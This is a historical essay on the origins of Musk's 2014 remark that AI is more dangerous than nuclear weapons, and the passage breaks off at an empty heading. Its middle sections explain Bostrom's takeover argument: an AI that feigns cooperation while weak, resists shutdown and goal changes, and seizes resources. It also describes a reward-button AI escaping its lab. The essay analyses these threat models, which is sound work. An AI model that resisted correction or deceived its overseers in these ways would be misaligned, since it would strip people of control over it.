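# Origins of Elon Musk's 2014 claim that AI is more dangerous than nukes

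## 2012 to July 2014: how Musk came to worry about AI

On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that artificial intelligence (AI) was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and chaired the solar power supplier SolarCity. He had invested in two AI companies and knew some of the people building the technology, but he was not an AI researcher.

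A superintelligence is a machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In these terms, Musk worried that people would build a superintelligence and that it would pose an existential risk.

The AI of the day looked nothing like that. In 2012, software made news by picking out cats on YouTube with 16% accuracy, according to *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times history of the period by Metz, Weise and colleagues. That autumn, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which recognised common objects well enough to surprise other scientists. The three then auctioned their services, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. The systems were still narrow,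 but large companies had started to pay a great deal for the people who could build them.

### The talk at the rocket factory

One of those people was Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer. In 2010 he had co-founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build a machine that could do anything the brain can. He met Musk in 2012 at a conference that the investor Peter Thiel's fund organised, and later visited SpaceX's factory outside Los Angeles. Over lunch in the canteen, they talked about Mars and the end of the world.

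The known accounts of that conversation all date from years later, and they differ on an important point. The earliest seems to be Maureen Dowd's, in Vanity Fair in March 2017. Bill Taylor reposted its opening for readers of Financial Advisor magazine. In Dowd's telling, Musk said colonising other planets was the most important project in the world. Hassabis replied that his own project, artificial superintelligence, was the most important. Musk answered that this was one reason to settle Mars, because people would need a bolt-hole if AI went rogue. Hassabis, amused, said the AI would simply follow them there.

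By 2023, the two men's roles had shifted in published accounts of the conversation. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk described Mars as insurance against world war, asteroids or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, and Musk sat silent for almost a minute, according to Isaacson. Metz and colleagues, writing three months later, report that Hassabis said the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't come along too, and that Musk had never thought of that danger.

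In Dowd's account, Musk already feared AI when he walked into the canteen, while in the 2023 accounts he got the fear from Hassabis. Musk (2024) backed the later version in *Complaint*, the lawsuit he filed that February against the AI company OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleged that Hassabis stressed the dangers of AI and that Musk's own concern grew from there. But a complaint is written to win a case, and this one draws on earlier journalism. Thiel had told Dowd about a DeepMind investor who joked, on leaving a meeting, that he ought to shoot Hassabis to save the human race. Musk's lawyers repeated the remark as proof that other people were frightened of DeepMind, without mentioning that it was a joke.

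It is probably impossible to know now who raised the subject first. It is much more certain that the conversation happened and focused on AI as a threat, since the accounts agree on this and Isaacson quotes Hassabis directly about the visit.

### DeepMind, Google and Vicarious

Soon after the visit, Musk invested in DeepMind. Isaacson writes that Musk put in $5 million as a way to monitor what the company was doing. According to Metz and colleagues, he broke his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run.

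An obvious objection to keeping watch this way is that the money also pays for the work. DeepMind's founders faced the same tension and saw no contradiction in it. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, told the Times reporters that the goal was to reduce the technology's downsides and had never been to stop or pause it.

Musk may also have helped draw Google to DeepMind, the outcome he liked least. According to Isaacson, a few weeks after the canteen talk Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive. Page later saw a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games, and he wanted to buy the company. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were both pursuing it.

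Musk heard of Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013. He and his PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. According to Isaacson, they made their last attempt at a party in Los Angeles, where they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype, trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. Musk argued that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry [Page]". They failed, and Google's purchase became public in January 2014, at a price that Metz and colleagues give as $650 million. Hassabis and his co-founders had made the sale conditional on no military use and an independent board to oversee the most general systems.

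The closet story comes from Isaacson in 2023 and, in much the same words, from Musk's 2024 complaint. On the Skype call, Musk was objecting to DeepMind's buyer, while the fear in the canteen was of a machine that turns on humanity, which would be dangerous whoever owned it. In the complaint he combined the two fears, arguing that advanced AI was especially dangerous when controlled by a closed, profit-making company. He was making the same charge against OpenAI, so the lawsuit may have influenced what he emphasized. When he talked about AI on television in June 2014, he mentioned Google's purchase of DeepMind only in passing and did not criticize it.

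The sale ended Musk's stake and made him a profit. Two months later, in March 2014, he invested in Vicarious. BGR's *Elon Musk* quoted the company's website, which stated its aim as reaching "human-level intelligence in vision, language, and motor control". Musk understood its method as essentially emulating the human brain. The timing is consistent with his wanting a new way to follow the field after losing one, but Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the actor Ashton Kutcher had also invested, presumably for more ordinary reasons.

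### The quarrel with Larry Page

The best-known story about Musk's fear of AI is that Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. The spelling of the word varies between accounts, and the date of the story is disputed.

Isaacson places the argument between Musk and Page at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. He writes that by then Musk had been raising the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in late-night talks at Page's house, and Page had been dismissing them. At the party, Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans or drive them extinct. Page asked why that would matter. He said that if a machine could be conscious, its consciousness would be worth as much as a person's, and the rise of such machines would be the next stage of evolution. When Page accused him of bias, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

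Metz and colleagues also place the quarrel at a birthday party in Napa Valley, but in July 2015. Their account, which draws on interviews with two people who were there, is more detailed. The party lasted three days and celebrated Musk's 44th birthday. The two men argued by a fire pit beside a swimming pool, and some of the more than 30 guests drew closer to listen. Page said that humans would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said that humanity would then be doomed. He later called Page's insult "the last straw", and the two men stopped speaking soon afterwards.

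Musk has given two dates for his exchange with Larry Page. His 2024 complaint puts it in 2013. On 28 April 2026, he testified to a federal jury in Oakland, in his case against OpenAI, about a meeting with Page in 2015. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, paraphrases him as saying that his concerns crystallised at that meeting. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?", and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived and called him a speciesist for objecting.

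The later date is better supported. The complaint adds almost nothing to the case for 2013, because its account of the quarrel appears to come from Isaacson. Musk's lawyers quote him as warning at the party that AI might end up "making our species irrelevant or even extinct", but those words are Isaacson's paraphrase. That leaves only Isaacson supporting 2013, while two guests and Musk's sworn evidence support the later date.

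Isaacson's order of events is loose elsewhere too. He presents Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015 as following from the only meeting of a safety council for DeepMind, held at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the council meeting, date it to 14 August 2015, about a month after the party.

Musk's testimony should be read with some caution. He told the court that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult, and a quarrel in the summer of 2015 fits that account better than one in 2013, since OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested in cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. The two friends also argued about AI constantly, so they may have had much the same argument at two birthday parties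 and later remembered them as one.

If the quarrel took place in July 2015, it came eleven months after Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons and cannot have caused the comparison. Even the 2013 date would not make it the origin of his fear, because in every version Musk is already warning that machines might finish off humanity, and Page insults him for saying so. The earlier late-night talks could still have hardened his view. Page was publicly an optimist by July 2014. In *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, a New York Times column from that month, Dowd (2014) quoted him predicting a "time of abundance" in which people would have more time for their families, although he was talking about jobs rather than extinction.

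### What Musk said in June 2014

The best evidence for what Musk thought before the tweet is an interview he gave to CNBC on 17 June 2014, after SpaceX had topped the channel's list of disruptive companies. Weiss (2014) described it in *Elon Musk*, published in Entrepreneur the next day. Julia Boorstin, one of the interviewers, asked why Musk, who made almost no outside investments, had just bought into Vicarious. Musk said he wasn't after a return but liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" with AI, and he thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there".

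Her colleague Kelly Evans asked what the danger was. Musk said there had been movies about it, like *Terminator*, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. Evans pressed him on which dangers he saw that anyone could do something about.

"I don't know," he said.

According to TheBlaze's *Why Billionaire Elon Musk Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Musk gave the same reply when asked what AI should be used for. He added that there were "some scary outcomes" and that people should try to make sure the outcomes are good.

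Musk's argument was thin, since he didn't explain how the harm would come about or propose a remedy. He did use *Terminator* to make one point, which was that the people who built the AI in the film "didn't expect" what they got. He compared their surprise to Monty Python's Spanish Inquisition, which nobody expects. He was worried about builders losing control of something they made for another purpose. His quoted words may not be exact, because Universe Today noted at the time that CNBC's transcript was close to what he said but didn't match it.

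Musk had said that the first people might get to Mars in 10 to 12 years, and Evans then suggested it as an escape if the robots rose up. Musk replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly."

This is Hassabis's line from the canteen, nearly three years before Dowd published it. Musk didn't credit Hassabis on air and could have thought of it himself, so the match doesn't prove the story. But it does show that nobody made up the Mars exchange later to give a famous warning a neat origin. Musk's remark about keeping an eye on AI likewise shows that Isaacson's explanation of the DeepMind stake wasn't invented later. The interview also suggests why AI might have bothered Musk more than asteroids did. He said that what mattered in the long term was a self-sustaining city on Mars, his insurance against catastrophe on Earth, but such a city would offer much less protection against a threat that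 could travel there.

### The Cambridge board and Barrat's book

In 2014 Musk also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge University founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. If he joined before August, that would be further evidence that his concern came before Bostrom's book, but the sources don't show whether he joined before or after the tweet. CSER welcomed him in an undated notice that mentions his public warnings about AI, which points to a date after the CNBC interview. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), dated 5 August, calls Bostrom a board member but describes Musk only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX. The University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014), a blog post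 of 1 September, lists Musk as an adviser. In late October CSER wrote that he had joined "several months ago".

Besides Bostrom's book, Musk recommended *Our Final Invention* by the documentary-maker James Barrat, calling it "also worth reading" in a follow-up tweet on 3 August. TechYes preserves the tweet in a copy of The Verge's report. Barrat argued that AI might overtake human intelligence in as little as a decade and could threaten human existence. His publisher says that Musk named the book one of five that everyone should read about the future, but gives no date. The book came out in 2013, so Musk could have read it before he spoke to CNBC, though nothing he said there shows that he had.

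Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book only the month before the tweet, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* noted on 4 August. Musk had talked about *Terminator* on television before it came out, and had first owned a stake in DeepMind at least five months before its publication. An advance copy might have reached him by June, but that would not explain the DeepMind stake.

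## August 2014: the tweet, Bostrom's argument and the comparison with nuclear weapons

In a single tweet, Musk called *Superintelligence* worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Copies of the tweet in news stories are dated 3 August, but Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* reports that he posted it on Saturday, which was 2 August. He probably posted it on Saturday evening in the United States, when it was already Sunday in Europe.

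In a second tweet with the same date, Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts up and is not needed after that.

The second tweet is in one way bolder than the first. "Potentially" leaves open how likely the danger is, whereas in the second tweet Musk said the odds were getting worse. But the boot loader image doesn't require humans to die out. It would also fit a species that builds its successor and then stops mattering, which is close to the future Larry Page reportedly welcomed as the next stage of evolution.

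It isn't certain that Musk had finished the book. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, wrote for ABC News that Musk commented after reading it, but gave its American release date as 1 September, four weeks away. Musk could easily have found a copy, though, since one blogger already had the Kindle edition on 26 July (*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, 2014).

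### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. He had meant to write about every existential risk, natural and man-made, but the chapter on AI outgrew the others, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks.

In June, Musk had been unable to tell CNBC how AI would do harm, but Bostrom proposed a mechanism. The Future of Humanity Institute introduces Bostrom's book by observing that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans dominate them because humans have cleverer brains. A machine that became more intelligent than humans could take over that dominant position. It might also do so quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making further improvements.

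The speed and power of a very intelligent machine matter mainly because it might not be kind. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, and he returned to the subject in a chapter of the book. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

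Bostrom argues that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily work out what is morally right and then do it. It could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths, even if such truths exist and move everyone who understands them. His orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that people will build a bad one. Bostrom allows that programmers might manage to build a machine that values human welfare, but he thinks a machine with a simple, pointless goal is probably easier to make.

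He then argues for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, gets smarter, has better technology and controls more resources.

Bostrom's example is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would calculate fewer digits if somebody switched it off or its programmers gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and because pi has no last digit, it would always have a reason to acquire more.

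While the machine is weak, its best plan may be to cooperate with people, because they supply its electricity and could switch it off. It would look perfectly safe. But if it ever reached a position where destroying humanity would yield more digits than cooperating, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn." It would not need malice to do this, because humans might be threats to it and, he notes, "they certainly constitute physical resources."

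A more modest goal might not help. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as rechecking had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

The argument also depends on the machine having a large lead, because people and companies want more resources too, and rivals keep them in check. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might gain a lead big enough to shape the future as it preferred. If this is right, its makers have to solve the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what they want, before they switch it on. Good behaviour in the laboratory would prove little, and a machine with a decisive lead would resist correction afterwards.

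The weakest part of Bostrom's argument is probably the assumption that one AI gets far ahead of the others. If many AIs improved at a similar pace, each would still have reasons to seek resources, but none could simply prevail, and Bostrom admits that powerful competitors complicate his reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. He also assumes a machine that pursues a fixed goal without limit, and in 2014 nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of that kind. He argues that such a machine would be dangerous if it existed, but doesn't show that one is coming.

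### What Bostrom had written about nuclear weapons

Musk's comparison was not an obvious summary of Bostrom's views. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He put nuclear holocaust second, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth. (Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down.)

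He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. He counted the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. He considered the Cold War arsenals a much greater existential risk, but did not count a war between India and Pakistan as one, because he thought humanity would recover.

Yet in the same paper he called nuclear Armageddon a mere prelude to the existential risks of the 21st century. He meant the risks from all the coming technologies together, including nanotechnology and engineered viruses, so the�claim is broader than Musk's tweet, though it sounds similar. By 2014 Bostrom had written a book on AI, and he may well have changed his ranking of the risks by then.

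### More dangerous in what sense?

Musk didn't explain what he meant by "more dangerous". He could have meant that the worst AI catastrophe would be worse than the worst nuclear war, that AI is more likely to end humanity, or that AI is harder to control.

The claim about the worst case is the easiest to defend, because Bostrom's pi machine would kill everyone and a nuclear war probably would not. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist who studied how AI might kill everyone, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

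Vermeer doubts that AI could easily cause human extinction by other means. His team found two routes that might work: a combination of engineered pathogens, or a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Either would require an AI that set out to cause extinction, controlled the necessary physical systems, got people to help it and hide what it was doing, and could keep operating once they were gone. He concluded that none of this could happen by accident. Bostrom could accept most of these requirements, because a machine with a harmless-sounding final goal might pursue extinction as a means to it. They disagree about how hard the remaining steps would be for something much cleverer than RAND's researchers.

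Likelihood is harder to judge, and the answer turns on what exactly one counts. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the risks facing humanity. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the figures for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported those for nuclear weapons. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

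| | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe, experts in the field | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction, experts in the field | 3% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their median forecasts suggests, roughly, that they expected one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. Hadshar wrote that they think AI "half as dangerous as nuclear weapons", but it would be just as fair to say "five times as dangerous" based on the extinction figures.

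The experts put AI higher on both measures rather than splitting in this way. About 30 AI experts gave the AI estimates and 13 nuclear experts gave the nuclear ones, and AI experts may be unusually worried about AI. But the 45 experts from other fields also put nuclear catastrophe at 8%, so the nuclear experts were not playing down their own subject.

It is not yet clear which group to believe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument changed neither group's views much. The institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that events had settled by mid-2025.

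A worse problem is that the extinction figures may depend on the answer format. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed to a public survey in which people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's forecasters were probably less prone to this. Even so, a gap between 0.38% and 0.074% is small compared with an effect of that size.

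The forecasters also finished a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute questioned a different panel in May and June 2026 for a newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Assuming AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The figure for AI was 2% if progress was slow.

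The institute also calculated how much of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median was about two-thirds with rapid AI progress and 30% with slow progress. So if AI advances quickly, the typical expert now considers it more likely than all other causes combined, including nuclear war, to kill even a tenth of humanity. If AI advances slowly, nuclear war could still be the greater risk, since it is part of the other 70%. However, a nuclear war that an AI started could count as an AI catastrophe, and some of the panel thought AI was becoming entangled with every other danger.

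Individual researchers also disagree. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Musk has put the probability at around 20%. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Bostrom's argument does support Musk on the question of control. A warhead has no goals and stays where its owners put it, so the danger comes from the people in charge and their mistakes. That danger is serious, and many of the tournament's forecasters cited false alarms and the Cuban missile crisis, but governments have had decades to learn from such scares. Bostrom noted in 2002 that people had learned to cope with older dangers by trial and error, and a superintelligence that resisted correction might not allow a second attempt. On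 the other hand, its makers could choose its goals or decide not to build it, whereas nuclear warheads already exist and nobody can choose the goals of a hostile nuclear state.

That is also the main objection to the tweet as a whole. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, while superintelligence was still hypothetical in 2014. Vermeer calls nuclear war a more "real, tangible" concern than AI doom. Musk conceded this by writing "potentially", since he was talking about what AI might become.

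The concession makes the claim easy to defend but rather weak. Almost any unbuilt technology whose worst case has no clear limit is potentially more dangerous than nukes. Whether people need to be "super careful" depends on how likely the worst case is, and Musk gave no estimate. Some people who build AI have since gone further. In September 2026, Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had written, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." That year's International AI Safety Report, cited in the same article, judged that existing systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control.

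### How the press reported it

Most reporters kept Musk's hedge, "potentially". Business Insider, the International Business Times and The Christian Science Monitor used the word in their headlines. Raw Story used it in its opening sentence and printed both tweets in full. ABC News used the similar "could be", but Newcomb then began, "It's not a nuclear war that Elon Musk fears the most. It's artificial intelligence," although Musk hadn't ranked his fears.

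News coverage about robots caused more confusion. The International Business Times wrote that Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising". Scripps News predicted either a war of extermination, as in *Terminator*, or enslavement by machines that use people as batteries, as in *The Matrix*. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on either scenario. Musk was partly to blame, since he had brought up *Terminator* in June.

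Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* gave the most careful explanation. It quoted Bostrom's passage on pi and described several other cases. In one, from Bostrom's colleague Daniel Dewey, engineers press a button to reward an AI for each correct answer. The AI escapes from the laboratory and turns much of the Earth into machines that guard the button and press it as fast as possible.

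Business Insider quoted Bostrom as saying the threat came from a possible future superintelligence, not from machine intelligence "the way it is today". It also cited a sceptic, the Berkeley professor Bruno Olshausen, who advised Vicarious, one of Musk's AI investments. Olshausen said that without a major and unforeseeable breakthrough, people did not yet need to worry about AI going out of control.

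### What the tweet did for Bostrom

People retweeted or favourited the tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor. CSER noted with some satisfaction that reporters had named it and Bostrom's institute among the few places studying such risks.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ranked 17th on the New York Times list of bestselling science books for August 2014, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. Musk's tweet probably helped, since the book made the list before its official American release and in the same month that he put it in the news. But nobody seems to have published sales figures from before and after the tweet, and a monthly ranking can't separate Musk's effect from that of reviews or interest in the subject. Bill Gates later recommended the book too.

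Bostrom already had some public recognition before Musk mentioned him. Foreign Policy magazine named him one of its top 100 global thinkers in 2009 and again in 2015, according to Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom*. After the tweet, he gained a different sort of fame. In November 2015, The New Yorker published a long profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), which begins with the surprise that such a dense book had become a bestseller.

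Bostrom's institute used Musk's tweet to advertise *Superintelligence*, next to praise from Bill Gates. It quoted Musk as saying "Worth reading… We need to be super careful with AI", but left out his comparison with nuclear weapons.

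## October to December 2014: "summoning the demon" and the replies from researchers

On 8 October 2014, two months after the tweet, Musk spoke with Walter Isaacson, later his biographer, at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco. "I don't think anyone realizes how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing," he said, and this time he described how it might do harm. According to *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014), he was worried about a recursively self-improving machine whose "utility function" was detrimental to humanity.

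A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. A machine built around one picks the action it expects to score highest and ignores anything the function leaves out. Musk's example was a program meant to get rid of spam email. If it improved itself far enough, it might conclude that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of humans. The International Business Times reported that the crowd laughed. When Isaacson asked whether he perhaps read too much science fiction, Musk said that was possible, then added "probably."

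In June, Musk had offered CNBC little more than a reference to *Terminator*. Now he was using two terms that appear in Bostrom's book. Both are older than the book, so he could have picked them up from Hassabis or someone at CSER. But he had recommended the book in between, and his spam filter example closely resembles Bostrom's pi machine, which also has a dull goal that leads to deadly results. This is good evidence that Musk had absorbed Bostrom's argument as well as his conclusion.

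Musk's version is easier to follow than Bostrom's, but the problem it describes is also easier to fix. Killing people would directly achieve the spam filter's goal, and a programmer could foresee that plan and forbid it. In Bostrom's version, harming people would help the machine achieve almost any goal, so forbidding one harmful plan would leave many others.

### The demon at MIT

On 24 October Musk spoke at the centenary symposium of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most of the questions were about space travel, according to the Mashable report quoted in Payne's (2014) *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event*. Just over an hour in, somebody asked whether Musk had plans to enter AI and whether the technology was close to ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* has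 a transcript.

Musk didn't really answer either question, but said people should be very careful with AI. If he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", "it's probably that." He was "increasingly inclined" to want some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", so that people didn't do something very foolish. He said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and compared it to the stories where a guy with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out.

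The questioner assumed that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would not be going to Mars. Musk said HAL was like a puppy dog compared with what he had in mind. Miriam Kramer of Live Science noticed that he was still so caught up in the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.

In October, Musk guessed that AI was a bigger threat to humanity than any other. This went further than his August tweet, in which he called AI "potentially" more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

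With the demon story, Musk added a claim about the people who build AI, that they are wrong to trust their precautions, as the man in the story trusts his holy water. DeepMind's founders, who had made an oversight board a condition of selling to Google, would fit that description. But Musk didn't explain why the precautions fail, as Bostrom had with his machine that behaves well only while it is weak. The holy water fails in the story only because of the demon's nature. A demon intends harm from the start, while Bostrom's machine has no malice, so the story explained the danger less well than the spam filter example had.

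Musk later put the point better in a clip from Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, which Fortune (2016) previewed. He said the biggest risk was that AI would follow the will of the people who set its utility function, rather than "develop a will of its own", and that this could end badly even if those people meant well.

A reader of Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014) asked mockingly whether people should fear computers because "Mikey lost control of the mops and brooms". This was presumably a reference to the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. The cartoon illustrates Bostrom's argument better than Musk's demon does, because the broom has no grudge against Mickey and does exactly what he told it to do.

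The Daily Dot, Slashdot and TIME put the demon in their headlines, and Live Science used "biggest existential threat". The Christian Science Monitor's headline was "Will the machines take over? Why Elon Musk thinks so", though at MIT Musk had only called AI a threat. None of the five headlines mentioned regulation, the only thing Musk had proposed that a government could do.

The headlines left out Musk's proposal, but the articles included it. Kramer quoted the whole passage near the top. Kedmey (2014), in TIME's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, left it to the second-last sentence and turned Musk's "maybe" into a call for an international regulatory framework, which was firmer than what he had said.

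### The deleted forecast

Three weeks later, Musk accidentally gave a date. On 14 November, Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss one another's ideas, published "The Myth of AI", a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. A comment by Musk appeared under it and soon disappeared.

SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has the fullest text of the warning. Musk wrote that progress in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, was "incredibly fast" and "close to exponential", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". He said the leading companies recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones escaping into the internet. As in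 his pentagram story, he questioned this confidence, writing "That remains to be seen."

A Reddit user had posted a screenshot of the message. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suspected a hoax because "10 years at most" seemed too overconfident and inarticulate for Musk. But his spokespeople confirmed that he had written it as an email to Edge's founder, John Brockman, and hadn't meant it for publication, according to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

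Musk wrote the email privately, so it is probably a better guide to what he believed than the "summoning the demon" remark. He told Brockman that he had "never raised this issue until recent months", which fits the public record, starting with his CNBC remarks in June. It fits less well with Isaacson's account, in which Musk was warning Larry Page about the danger "almost obsessively" by 2013, unless Musk meant that he had not raised it in public. He also cited his exposure to DeepMind. His stake there had ended with the sale to Google about ten months earlier, but he may still have been hearing from people inside.

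The five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024. On the natural reading, Musk was wrong, because no superintelligence existed by either date. He had said he wasn't talking about narrow AI, the kind built for one task, and he went on to write about superintelligences escaping.

Musk's wording makes his prediction hard to refute, because he gave a timeframe for the "risk" of something without defining the something. LessWrong readers noticed this at once. One pointed out that it might mean anything from a stock market crash to the end of the world, and another would have counted bots that eliminated a tenth of all jobs. If Musk meant only that a risk would exist, then no number of years without an incident could prove him wrong, and he had predicted very little. He has since kept to a similar timeframe, saying in a later interview quoted by Gizmodo that AI might exceed the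 sum of all human intelligence "in five or six years".

### Stephen Hawking's warnings

Reporters often paired Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had spoken up first. In May 2014, a month before Musk's CNBC interview, Hawking published an article in The Independent with Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would hardly reply "call us when you get here", yet people were treating AI more or less that way. They also complained that there was little serious research on the risks outside a few nonprofit institutes.

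They also separated two worries that Musk tended to treat as one. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it at all.

Hawking gave his more famous warning on 2 December, when asked about the new software he used to speak. He told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans, who were limited by slow biological evolution. Like Musk in his demon remark, Hawking didn't say what goals the machine would have. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". But Carpenter also said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us,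 ignore us or destroy us.

Musk and Hawking moved in the same small circle, so their matching warnings may not have been independent. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to CSER, and Musk joined them that year.

### "People who are in tech but not AI"

Many of the replies began by questioning who was giving the warning. Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, complained on 10 November of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". Popular Science told readers that real AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, despite Musk's "spooky stories". *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quoted that article to dispute it.

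The complaint was fair as applied to Musk and Hawking, who didn't build AI, but it didn't fit Russell even in 2014. It fits far fewer people now. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI, both came to take the danger seriously. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed AI researchers first among the groups backing its statement against unsafe superintelligence.

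### Whether a machine would want to harm anyone

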